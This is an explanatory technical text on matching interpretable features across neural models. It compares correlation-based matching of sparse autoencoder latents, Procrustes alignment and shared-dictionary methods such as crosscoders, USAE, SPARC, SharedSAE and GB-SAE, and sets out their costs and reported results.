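The assumed times are much longer than the 17 to 22 seconds that crowd workers took per response. That seems right for a label that other people will rely on, because reading 20 passages at 10 seconds each takes over 3 minutes, and the expert then has to write the description and try it on weaker examples. But nobody has measured either time, and an expert who spent only 20 seconds on every label and every match would finish all 45 pairs in 61 hours, a tenth of the original estimate.

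With the original times, matching takes more hours than labelling once there are five or more models, and automated labelling widens the gap. If a language model writes the labels and the expert spends one minute checking each, labelling falls from 167 hours to 33, but the total only falls from 617 hours to 483, 93% of which is matching. The labels would cost at most about $260, even with the most capable language models.

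A language model could judge the matches as well. The 45 pairs contain 9,000 nominations in total. If judging each one cost 20 cents, as judging a latent did for Boltz-1, the total would be $1,800. The expert would then check a sample, much as Colin and colleagues relied on a sample of latents to rate each model. Whether this is good enough depends on how often the language model is wrong, and saving 450 hours would help little if the language model's mistakes were concentrated in the unusual features the expert most wanted to find.

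If the expert in the example picked latents at random, few would have their partners in the other model's sample. With 200 latents picked from each dictionary of 8,192, only about five would, even if every latent had exactly one partner in the other dictionary. The expert would need to coordinate the selection across models, for example by using the same images or passages for every model, as Colin and colleagues did. Otherwise the software has to search the whole other dictionary, and the candidate partners it returns will mostly be latents that nobody has labelled.

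Without nominations, the expert would face 200 × 200 = 40,000 candidate matches for each pair of models. At 3 minutes per candidate, that is 2,000 hours per pair, about a year of full-time work, and 90,000 hours for all 45 pairs. The expert would rule out most candidates quickly by reading their labels, but even at one second per candidate, the 45 pairs would take 500 hours.

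## Can software match features after each model has been analysed separately?

Software can match features from separately analysed models by finding latents that are active in the same places when the models run on the same inputs. This requires no labels and little computation. The number of matches depends on the rule for accepting a match and on chance differences between dictionaries that are unrelated to the models.

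### Correlating latents

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and pair the positions that cover the same words.
2. Record how active every latent is at every position.
3. Compute the correlation between each latent of model A and each latent of model B.
4. Find each latent's best partner, meaning the latent of the other model with the highest correlation.
5. Keep a pair only if each latent is the other's best partner and their correlation exceeds a threshold.

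The correlation is the same one used in the earlier discussion of chained matches. It is unaffected by differences in scale and does not use the latents' directions, so the two models can have different widths.

Here is an invented example with three latents per model and a threshold of 0.7. The labels are only there for the reader.

| | B1: cats | B2: any foreign language | B3: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
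| A1: cats | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| A2: pets | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| A3: French text | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

A1 and B1 are each other's best partners, with a correlation of 0.92, so the program keeps the pair. A2's best partner is also B1, but B1's best partner is A1, so the program rejects A2 with B1 even though their correlation of 0.72 is above the threshold. It also rejects B3 with A2, because A2 is B3's best partner but B1 is A2's. A3 and B2 are each other's best partners, but their correlation of 0.55 is below the threshold. The program therefore finds one match out of a possible three.

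Other matching rules give different results. A one-way search from A to B, with the same threshold, would match both A1 and A2 to B1. The Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, would pair A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. It pairs as many features as it can, so it also needs a similarity threshold afterwards.

### From image neurons to language models

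*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used mutual best partners to find neurons that behave alike in different image models. The researchers generated 1,600 images with one model, ran them through several others, and kept a pair of neurons if each was among the other's five best partners. They matched each model's neurons to the generator's, then joined the matches that shared a generator neuron. This is the reference-model design, so the results couldn't include a concept that the generator lacked.

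About 50 concepts typically emerged. The researchers identified each one by looking at example images, so a person had to interpret it only once for all the models. They could also generate new images that reproduced a neuron's activity. In one case, this showed that a neuron that might have seemed to represent hats actually represented the colour red.

Rosetta Concepts, a 2024 method by Kowal and colleagues, moved from single neurons to concept vectors. Thasarathan and colleagues describe it as extracting these vectors from video models by analysing shared examples.

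Neuron matching has since been applied to large language models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about 10 million tokens per pair. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. When the total rises 50-fold, from 40,000 to 2 million, the number of matched neurons therefore rises only about 7- to 15-fold, and their share of the total falls to between a seventh and a third of its original value. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the result.

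Their explanation is that the most useful features have their own neurons, and these neurons recur in other models, while less useful features share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. Sparse autoencoders should help because they are designed to separate such mixtures.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested automatic matching on two small language models with different architectures, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents for every layer of each model. For each Pythia latent, they then searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent that correlated best with it over a million tokens of text. These best correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of them were above 0.95. The same search among neurons found almost no similarity. Matched latents were usually at about the same relative depth, which supports pairing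 layers by depth, at least for these two models.

The search was generous because it took the highest of nearly 590,000 correlations and allowed several Pythia latents to have the same partner. Wang and colleagues report reaching the same conclusion when they searched from Mamba to Pythia.

Their highest correlations mostly belonged to simple latents, such as those for a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Latents for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents may both activate on passages about a theme but differ in which passages activate them most, which lowers their correlation. A threshold of 0.7 will therefore discard many of the matches an auditor would find most interesting, but a lower threshold would admit more false matches.

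Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, filtered their matches more strictly. They paired each latent with its best partner and then removed three kinds of pairs:

- pairs in which a latent was most active on punctuation, spaces or padding
- pairs whose five most activating tokens had no keyword in common
- pairs in which several latents had the same partner

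They typically kept about 20% of the pairs, with a range of 10% to 30%. Between Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, they kept only 7%. That figure is not a reliable measure of how many features these closely related models share, because one dictionary had twice as many latents as the other, the two used different training methods, and the text contained only 10,000 tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active about once in the sample, which is too little to establish a correlation.

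Lan and colleagues also tried to pair latents by meaning instead of activity, which worked well in some cases but not consistently. Pairing by meaning would have let them compare models with different tokenizers, which their correlation method couldn't do. Ognev and colleagues list the need for a common tokenizer among the weaknesses of matching after the fact, but aligning positions in the text can remove that need. Dravid and colleagues used this approach to compare model families with different tokenizers, such as Pythia and Qwen 2.5.

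### Two dictionaries for the same model

A latent may lack a partner only because of a gap in the other model's dictionary, and such gaps are common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. The dictionaries differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

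Because both dictionaries described the same activation space, Paulo and Belrose could compare the latents' directions without correlating their activity. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They did this once with the encoder directions, which are used to detect latents, and once with the decoder directions, which are used to rebuild activations. They counted a latent as shared if it was paired with the same latent both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

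Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these unmatched latents were noise, but others were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on the detection test. The algorithm paired it with a latent in the other dictionary that responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. An analyst comparing two models could easily have reported the citation latent as unique to one of them.

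If an analyst unknowingly compared a model with an exact copy of itself, using two dictionaries of 8,192 latents and getting a match rate of 42%, about 4,750 latents would have no partner and would look like possible differences between the models. To avoid this error, the analyst needs a second dictionary for one of the models as a control. If 40% of latents match between the models and 42% match between two dictionaries for the same model, the comparison provides very little evidence of a difference.

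As a control, Wang and colleagues compared two sets of dictionaries for the same Pythia model. The best correlation averaged 0.81, compared with 0.76 between Pythia models trained from different seeds and 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. Pythia and Mamba therefore fell 0.26 short of a perfect correlation, but two sets of dictionaries for the same model already fell 0.19 short. These averages don't isolate causes exactly, but they suggest that retraining the dictionary mattered much more than changing the architecture.

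| Comparison | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba (Wang and colleagues) | Best partner, one way | Over 30% above 0.95; mean 0.74 |
| Same Pythia model, new dictionaries (Wang and colleagues) | Best partner, one way | Mean 0.81 |
| Eight pairs of language models (Lan and colleagues) | Best partner, then three filters | Typically 20% kept |
| Same Pythia model, new dictionary (Paulo and Belrose) | One-to-one, cosine of at least 0.7 | 42% shared |
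| Same Llama 3 8B model, new dictionary (Paulo and Belrose) | One-to-one, cosine of at least 0.7 | 30% shared |

The percentages in the table can't be ranked against each other, because each group counted something different.

### One feature, two latents

One-to-one matching also fails when one dictionary has a single latent for a feature and the other divides it among several. Researchers call this division feature splitting. Paulo and Belrose describe it as happening when a dictionary gets larger and several narrow latents replace a broad one.

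Suppose model A has the latent for pets from the earlier example, and model B has separate latents for cats and dogs, each of which correlates with A's latent at about 0.71. Under the same assumptions, a latent split into k parts would correlate with each part at about 1/√k, or 0.58 for three parts and 0.5 for four. With a threshold of 0.7, software would match at most one part of a latent split in two, and no part of a latent split into three or more. The sum of B's latents for cats and dogs would correlate almost perfectly with A's latent for pets, but a program that only compares individual latents would miss this match.

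*Rosetta Neurons* dealt with a related problem, in which several neurons represent the same concept. It also matched the generator's neurons with each other and grouped those that matched. This works for duplicates because they are active on the same inputs. It wouldn't group the latents for cats and dogs, which are active on different inputs.

A narrow latent can also activate in place of a broad one. Paulo and Belrose mention a latent for words that start with L that may stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate latent for that word. If this happens in one model's dictionary but not in the other's, the two latents for L will be less correlated, even if both models represent the letter in the same way.

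### More consistent dictionaries

Researchers can reduce the disagreement between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders that penalize active latents agreed more across seeds than those using TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported agreement above 90% with smaller dictionaries of that kind. Longer training also helped, but larger dictionaries reduced agreement. Paulo and Belrose cite Marks and colleagues (2024), who got better dictionaries by training two together and forcing them to align.

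Another approach is to combine several dictionaries. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tried two ways of doing this in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*. One was to train several sparse autoencoders from different starting weights and average the rebuilt activations. The other was to train each new sparse autoencoder on whatever the earlier ones had failed to rebuild. They report that combined dictionaries were more stable across training runs than a single dictionary with the same number of latents.

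Combining dictionaries joins their lists of latents end to end, so eight lists of 8,192 latents become one of 65,536. Averaging also leaves duplicates, because dictionaries trained from different seeds still share some features. Gadgil and colleagues tested consistency within one model at a time. Greater consistency should make comparisons between models more reliable, but an analyst may have to label more latents to get it.

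Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, some of the disagreement will remain however well researchers train the dictionaries, because they can reasonably divide the same activations in more than one way.

### Rotating many models towards an average

Procrustes alignment avoids the disagreement between dictionaries because it compares whole activations. Let X and Y hold the activations of two models on the same inputs, one row per input, with each column centred on zero. The method looks for the rotation R (reflections also count) that brings Y as close as possible to X:

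minimize ‖X − YR‖² over all R with RᵀR = I

The solution comes from one standard calculation, the singular value decomposition. If YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

For example, if X has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), Y has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and we skip the centring, the formula gives the matrix R with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. R takes (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the two models' activations now match exactly. If the models have different widths, researchers can pad the shorter activations with zeros.

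A map that can also stretch the activations would fit better. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) explains that such a map can be undesirable for measuring similarity because it may remove differences that researchers want to measure. A rotation leaves all distances and angles within a model unchanged.

Generalized Procrustes analysis, which builds the common space described earlier, replaces X with an average M over all N models. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) gives the problem as

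minimize Σ ‖XᵢRᵢ − M‖² over the rotations R₁, …, R_N and the average M

The software alternates between two updates because no formula solves this in one step. It updates the rotations by solving an ordinary Procrustes problem for each model, then updates the average. Neither update can increase the total error.

Achara and colleagues tested the method on TED talks translated into ten languages, with a separate language model for each language. They tried to find a sentence's translation by taking the sentence's activation in one model and looking for the closest activation in another.

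| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation for every pair | 57.1% | 47.1% | 43.0% |
| Rotation to a common average | 57.2% | 47.4% | 43.3% |
| Linear maps that can also stretch | 62.8% | 53.1% | 48.7% |
| Common average plus a correction | 63.7% | 55.3% | 50.3% |

Using a common average was only marginally more accurate than aligning each pair separately. The extra accuracy in the last row came from a correction that can make changes a rotation can't. The correction is a small neural network, shared by all the models, that moves each model's activation for a sentence closer to the average direction across models.

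The correction depends on the average being good. Achara and colleagues tried it on a pair of image models after replacing 75% of the images used for alignment with outlines. With rotation alone, a simple classifier trained on one model's activations was right 67% of the time on the other's. Adding the correction lowered this to 57%. Someone looking for differences between models also has a reason to avoid the correction, because it is designed to bring the models closer to agreement.

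None of these experiments matched latents or used labels. An analyst could rotate the latents' directions into the common space and compare them there, but would again find missing latents and split features. Alignment can also help carry labels over to a new model, as Puri and colleagues do in *Atlas-Alignment*.

### The work that remains

Matching sparse latents after each model has been analysed separately should take little computation, because software only has to multiply the values of latents that are active at the same position. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, but fewer than 300 are active on an average token, so comparing two such dictionaries would take around 90,000 multiplications per token. A million tokens would take around 90 billion, which is little work for a modern processor. Thasarathan and colleagues call matching after the fact "computationally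 prohibitive for many models", a concern that is fairer for neurons than for sparse latents, because many neurons are active to some degree on most inputs.

Expert time is harder to reduce. In the earlier example with ten models, an expert judged 9,000 suggested matches at three minutes each, which took 450 hours. If 30% of them had correlations above 0.95, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and the expert accepted those unread, the remaining 6,300 would take 315 hours. The 135 hours saved would mostly have been spent on simple features such as single words and punctuation marks. The expert would still have to read the complex cases, where a correlation of 0.5 could mean a split feature, a related theme or a coincidence.

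Each model also keeps its own dictionary and most of its own labels. A latent can reuse the label of its match in another model, but a latent without a match needs a new label. Suppose ten models have dictionaries of 8,192 latents each, and 20% of the latents in each of nine models match latents in the tenth. Labelling all ten separately takes 81,920 labels. Reusing labels for matched latents reduces this to about 67,200, which is 18% fewer.

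## How does one shared dictionary replace matching in pairs?

A shared dictionary gives all the models one numbered list of latents, so latent 279 should stand for the same feature in each model. Nobody has to search for matching latents, because they have the same number. An expert can label latent 279 once for all the models, provided that training has made it mean the same thing in each.

In most designs, the models share only the numbering of the latents. Each model keeps its own encoder and decoder, so a dictionary of 8,192 latents for two models contains 16,384 directions. Nobody has to compare one model's directions with the other's, so it doesn't matter that their coordinates are incompatible.

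Numbering the latents the same way for every model helps only if training rewards agreement, so researchers train on groups of activations that the models computed for the same image or passage. The designs differ mainly in which model's activation determines the latents and which activations the latents must reconstruct.

### Computing the latents from all the models at once

The crosscoder is the earliest of these designs for language models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced it mainly to compare the layers of one model, but also tried it on different models. For models m = 1, …, N with activations xₘ, it computes

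f = ReLU(Σₘ Eₘxₘ + b)

x̂ₘ = Dₘf + bₘ

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The encoders' outputs go into one sum, which gives a single list of latents f, and every decoder rebuilds its own model's activation from that list. Training minimizes

Σₘ ‖xₘ − x̂ₘ‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₘ ‖Dₘ,ᵢ‖)

where Dₘ,ᵢ is model m's direction for latent i. The second part penalizes active latents and takes the place of TopK.

The penalty affects how readily the crosscoder merges two models' features. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 in each of two models. One shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty per unit of activity, and two separate latents also add 2, so merging saves a dictionary entry but doesn't reduce the penalty. If the penalty used the combined length, √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, merging would reduce it, and training might merge different features that tend to occur together. Lindsey and colleagues used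 the sum of the lengths in all their experiments.

Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder for all the layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because it didn't have to store the same feature once per layer. But at large training budgets it needed about twice the computation to reach a given loss. They describe the crosscoder as doing, during training, the clustering that an analyst would otherwise do afterwards.

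f has only one value per latent, computed from all the models together, which is a drawback for comparing models. If latent 279 has the value 5, an auditor can't tell from that number how much each model contributed. To examine one model, the auditor also has to run all the others, or leave them out of the sum and use the latents in a way that training never covered.

### Letting one model supply the latents

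The universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) of Thasarathan and colleagues computes the latents from one model at a time. At each training step, the software picks a model i at random, computes its latents, and uses them to rebuild the activations of every model j:

z = TopK(Eᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ))

x̂ⱼ = Dⱼz for every model j

The loss adds up the N reconstruction errors, but each step updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. If CLIP's latents leave out something DINO's decoder needs, DINO's error rises and training adjusts CLIP's encoder. After training, an analyst can run any of the models alone.

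Thasarathan and colleagues chose this schedule as a compromise. Encoding and decoding all the models at every step would have taken too much memory and computation, while picking a random pair of models made training converge slowly. They also use the common numbering to check what a latent means. For each model, they generate an image that activates the latent as strongly as possible, then compare the images.

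USAE doesn't directly require two encoders to use the same latents for the same picture. CLIP's encoder could represent a cat with latent 279 and DINO's with latent 5,012, as long as every decoder had a cat direction under both numbers. The decoders would still reconstruct all the activations well, but latent 279 would be inactive for DINO on pictures of cats. Because the duplicate would waste a dictionary entry, training discourages it, though perhaps only weakly.

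### Selecting the same latents for every model

SPARC, the method of Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, removes this freedom by adding up the models' scores before selecting latents:

hₘ = Eₘ(xₘ − bₘ) + cₘ

I = the k latents with the largest totals in Σₘ hₘ

zₘ = ReLU(hₘ) for the latents in I, and 0 for all others

x̂ₘ = Dₘzₘ + bₘ

Here cₘ is another learned offset. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call the selection step Global TopK. The usual alternative applies TopK to each model's scores separately.

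Suppose models A and B process the same French poem about a cat, and k is 2. The scores are invented, and the latents are labeled as if training had already aligned them.

| Latent | Score in A | Score in B | Separate TopK keeps it in | Sum | Global TopK keeps it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cats | 3.0 | 1.2 | A | 4.2 | A and B |
| 2: French text | 2.0 | 2.6 | A and B | 4.6 | A and B |
| 3: pets | 1.0 | 2.2 | B | 3.2 | neither |
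| 4: poetry | 0.4 | 0.3 | neither | 0.7 | neither |

With separate TopK, the analyst sees "cats" in A and "pets" in B, and might report a difference between the models. With Global TopK, both models keep latents 1 and 2. Their values remain separate, (3.0, 2.0) for A and (1.2, 2.6) for B, so the analyst can still see that the latent for cats is more active in A. However, B keeps a score of 1.2 instead of its second-highest score, 2.2, which usually makes B's activation harder to rebuild.

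Selecting the same number doesn't guarantee the same meaning. Latent 1 could stand for cats in A and, in B, for some other property of the same passages. SPARC therefore adds cross-reconstruction to the loss:

Σₘ e(xₘ, Dₘ(zₘ)) + λ Σₘ≠ₙ e(xₙ, Dₙ(zₘ))

The function e is a normalized squared error, and Dₙ(zₘ) is model n's activation as rebuilt by its decoder from model m's latents. In the example, B's decoder rebuilds B's activation from A's values by adding 3.0 times B's direction for latent 1 and 2.0 times its direction for latent 2. If B's direction for latent 1 doesn't stand for cats, the error will be large. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues set λ to 1 because higher values made each model's own reconstruction worse and barely improved cross-reconstruction.

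Across the dictionary sizes and values of k tested, Global TopK raised the error of a model's own reconstruction by 0.03 to 0.06 and lowered the cross-reconstruction error by 0.04 to 0.16. This tradeoff suits someone comparing models, but someone studying a single model would do better with a dedicated SAE.

### Do the latents agree across three encoders?

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested SPARC on DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, using photographs and captions from the Open Images dataset. The dictionary had 8,192 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. They trained USAE themselves on the same data, using its official code and the same dictionary size, limit on active latents and number of passes through the data.

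They first counted the latents that were active on at least some inputs in all three encoders. Then they compared what each latent responded to, using the label counts from its 50 most activating images in each encoder. They measured the overlap between encoders as

Σ min(a_c, b_c) / Σ max(a_c, b_c)

where a_c and b_c are the two counts for label c. If one encoder's top images have 40 labels for cats and 10 for dogs, and another's have 30 and 20, the overlap is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20) = 0.67.

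| Method | Cross-reconstruction in the loss | Latents active in all three | Mean concept overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC (Global TopK) | yes | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| Global TopK | no | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Separate TopK | yes | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Separate TopK | no | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| USAE | built in | 45.3% | 0.22 |

The first measure, the share of latents active in all three encoders, is weak evidence of agreement. Separate TopK without cross-reconstruction amounts to training three unrelated dictionaries, yet 85.7% of its latents are active in all three encoders. Its concept overlap of 0.17 is a more useful baseline, which USAE barely exceeds at 0.22 and SPARC far exceeds at 0.80.

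Most of SPARC's gain comes from Global TopK, which alone raises the overlap from 0.17 to 0.73. Adding cross-reconstruction raises the overlap to 0.80, but also increases the share of latents that are never active from under 2% to 15.6%.

Part of the high overlap follows from the way SPARC selects latents. A latent can be active in DINO only on images for which it was also selected in CLIP, so both lists of 50 images come from the same pool. The test therefore doesn't show whether DINO would have selected the latent from its own scores.

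SPARC also explained more of the variation in the activations than USAE. Averaged over the three encoders, SPARC's explained variance was 0.69 with a model's own latents and 0.51 for cross-reconstruction, compared with 0.41 and 0.29 for USAE. USAE's average is low largely because it reached only 0.11 on DINO. The matched training schedule may have disadvantaged USAE, because it updates each encoder on only about a third of the steps, while SPARC updates all three on every step.

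Agreement made single latents slightly worse at capturing labelled concepts. For each of 432 labels, the researchers trained a simple classifier that could use only one latent and measured its prediction error. Guessing gives an error of 0.69. SPARC's average errors for the three encoders were between 0.54 and 0.56, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 for separate TopK with the same cross-reconstruction loss and about 0.64 or 0.65 for USAE.

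### Ten encoders in one dictionary

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also trained SPARC on ten encoders at once, five for images and five for text. This is the largest number of models in any of these tests, but they measured only reconstruction, not concept overlap. Explained variance was positive for all 90 cross-reconstructions, averaging about 0.40 and ranging from 0.12 to 0.73. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation. With separate TopK, some values were far below 0, the lowest being −222.

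Results varied widely between models. DINO's explained variance from its own latents fell from 0.69 with three encoders to 0.38 with ten, while that of CLIP's text encoder rose from 0.73 to 0.79. The mix of encoders is a more likely reason for DINO's drop than their number alone, because DINO still reached 0.68 in a test with five image encoders. Half of the ten encoders process captions, so adding up the scores favours latents that are useful for text. An analyst who puts nine similar models and one unusual one in the same dictionary should expect it to describe the unusual model worst.

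Global TopK doesn't always prevent bad reconstructions either. When the researchers combined only DINO, ViT and another image model called Swin, Swin's explained variance was −1.57 even when it was reconstructed from its own latents. With USAE, it was 0.15.

In the ten-encoder test, USAE's explained variance for E5, a text encoder, was between 0.790 and 0.794 whichever model supplied the latents, even if it was an image model. This looks odd, because E5's own latents should contain much more information about the caption than those of a model that only saw the picture. It is a reason to be careful with the USAE results, which are better than SPARC's for some text encoders and much worse for most image encoders.

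### Keeping one model from dominating the selection

Adding up raw scores works badly when the models' scores differ greatly in scale. Suppose B's scores in the example were 100 times larger: 120 for cats, 260 for French text, 220 for pets and 30 for poetry. The totals would be 123, 262, 221 and about 30, so both models would keep "French text" and "pets", the same two features B would have selected alone.

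Ognev and colleagues met this problem with four small language models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, whose typical activations differ in length by three orders of magnitude. With raw scores, Gemma contributed 93% of the total, Qwen 7%, and the other two almost nothing. Their method, SharedSAE, divides each model's scores by their overall length before adding them:

I = the k latents with the largest totals in Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖, where aₘ = ReLU(hₘ)

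In the example, the totals become 1.13 for cats, 1.25 for French text, 0.87 for pets and 0.19 for poetry, however large B's activations are. Both models again keep "cats" and "French text". SharedSAE uses the rescaled scores only to select latents, and the selected latents have their original values. Ognev and colleagues report that SPARC rescales the activations themselves before encoding them, which discards information about their size.

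SharedSAE's second change helps when only one model is analyzed. If B runs alone in the example, its own scores select "French text" and "pets", but training with Global TopK prepared its decoder for "French text" and "cats". SharedSAE therefore uses the combined scores on only half of the training steps. On the other half, it picks one model at random and uses that model's selection for every model, so the decoders also learn to work with latents that a single model selected.

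The third change is in cross-reconstruction. Before passing model m's scores to model n's decoder, SharedSAE multiplies them by ‖hₙ‖ / ‖hₘ‖, the ratio of the lengths of the two models' scores. When A's scores go to B's decoder in the rescaled example, they grow by a factor of about 96. The loss is

(1/N) Σₘ e(xₘ, x̂ₘ) + (1/(N(N − 1))) Σₘ≠ₙ e(xₙ, x̂ₘ→ₙ)

plus a small term that revives unused latents. Here x̂ₘ→ₙ is model n's activation rebuilt from model m's rescaled latents.

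Ognev and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, in shorter experiments with less data than their main test:

- Raw scores in the sum lowered the average explained variance only slightly, from 93.0% to 91.9% of what dedicated SAEs achieved. The loss fell on the three models that Gemma outweighed.
- Without the steps on which one model selects alone, Gemma's explained variance when run by itself was 0.16 instead of 0.73.
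- Without the rescaling, cross-reconstruction failed completely, with an explained variance of −42.
- Without cross-reconstruction in the loss, each model's own reconstruction was as good as before, but explained variance from another model's latents fell from 0.60 to 0.04.

The last result shows that a dictionary can reconstruct every model's activations well without being shared in any useful sense. An analyst who wants to know whether latents agree across models has to measure that separately.

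The rescaling requires the target activation, because it uses the length of the scores that the program computes from it. If the program uses a fixed learned factor for each model instead, explained variance in cross-reconstruction drops from 0.60 to 0.55. This limitation doesn't affect an analyst who only wants to see one model's latents.

### SharedSAE on four language models

In the main test, Ognev and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 128 active at once, and trained on 3.9 million text positions they had aligned across the four tokenizers. They trained every method until its results levelled off or it reached 64 passes through the data. They ran SPARC from its authors' code and wrote their own versions of USAE and the crosscoder. They say no code was available for USAE, but Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used official code for it.

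The table also shows how well each model still predicted text after the researchers replaced one layer's activations with the reconstruction. A score of 1 means predictions were as good as before, and 0 means the reconstruction was no better than a constant average.

| Method | Mean explained variance | Gemma alone | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, one model selecting | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.957 |
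| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, all models selecting | 0.732 | 0.631 | not measured |
| SPARC, one model selecting | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE explained about 3% less variance than dedicated SAEs and lost very little of the ability to predict text. The predicted probabilities diverged somewhat more from the original, at 0.330 against 0.274 for dedicated SAEs. Three training runs with different seeds agreed to within 0.003 in explained variance, so the lead over USAE is unlikely to be due to chance.

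Most of SPARC's shortfall comes from Gemma. On the other three models, SPARC with one model selecting averages 0.734, and USAE averages 0.751. Because SPARC discards the size of each activation, Ognev and colleagues supplied the true size when measuring the reconstruction, which wouldn't be available in practice. With a fixed size per model instead, SPARC's mean with one model selecting falls from 0.613 to 0.490.

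Ognev and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with matching after the fact. They ran each model alone and correlated the activity of the same shared latent across models, which gave a median correlation of 0.785. When they instead paired each latent in a dedicated SAE with its best-correlated partner in another model's SAE, the median was 0.428, even though several latents could share a partner. Two dedicated SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds reached 0.77. The shared dictionary therefore agreed across different models about as well as two separate dictionaries agree on one model, which suggests that it avoids much of the chance disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found.

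A shared dictionary doesn't remove all disagreement between models. When each of the four models selected latents alone, all four selected the same latent in 59 of 128 cases at a typical text position. In a test on synthetic data with 512 known concepts in three artificial models, the shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as free matching did, and better than separate dictionaries. Real models probably share fewer features than artificial ones built from a single list.

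SPARC did worse than SharedSAE on the correlation test. Its median correlation was 0.937 when all the models selected latents together and 0.000 when each selected alone. Even then, the models shared some latents. Gemma used only 7,719 of the 32,768 latents when selecting alone, whereas OLMo used 31,097, but on the latents that Gemma did use, its correlation with each of the other models was between 0.74 and 0.77. SPARC had learned a shared core of about a quarter of the dictionary, and the models didn't agree on the remaining latents, which were rarely active. The high overlap in SPARC's own tests could hide a similar pattern, because all the encoders took part in the selection there.

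### Sharing the directions as well

Zhu and Luo object that all these methods align only the numbers of the latents, while the directions still belong to separate models. Their gated bottleneck sparse autoencoder (GB-SAE) has one encoder for all the models and one set of directions for the shared latents. It also gives each model a private dictionary for whatever the others lack. It works in four steps:

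1. A fixed random matrix Pᵢ converts model i's activation to a common width of 768: aᵢ = Pᵢxᵢ.
2. The common encoder computes the latents: zᵢ = TopK(ReLU(Eaᵢ + b)).
3. A learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each latent, divides them into a shared part sᵢ = g ⊙ zᵢ and a private part pᵢ = (1 − g) ⊙ zᵢ, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.
4. The shared dictionary D and the private dictionary Dᵢ rebuild the activation together: âᵢ = Dsᵢ + Dᵢpᵢ.

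If a latent has the value 2 and its gate is 0.9, then 1.8 goes to the shared dictionary and 0.2 to the private one. The gate is the same for every model. The loss includes a term g(1 − g), where g is the gate. This term is largest at 0.5, so it pushes each gate towards 0 or 1.

The loss has three more terms. The first measures the error of the full reconstruction. The second measures the error when only the shared part is used, which keeps the private dictionaries from doing all of the reconstruction. The third compares the shared latents of every pair of models on the same part of an image and penalizes differences in which latents are active and how strongly.

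Zhu and Luo tested GB-SAE on three image models, ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, with 6,144 latents and 32 active at once. On average, it explained 0.60 of the variance, or 0.54 with the shared part alone, compared with 0.71 for a dedicated SAE. When they added ConvNeXt as a fourth model, the figures were 0.62 and about 0.55. They conclude that the shared dictionary contains most of what is needed to rebuild the activations.

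This doesn't show that the models use the same latents, because each model's activation is rebuilt from its own latents. Three dedicated dictionaries, joined end to end and treated as one shared dictionary, could also score high. Zhu and Luo compare their 0.54 with cross-reconstruction scores of 0.20 for USAE and 0.41 for SPARC, but those methods had to rebuild one model's activation from another's latents, which is harder. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the measures are only roughly comparable.

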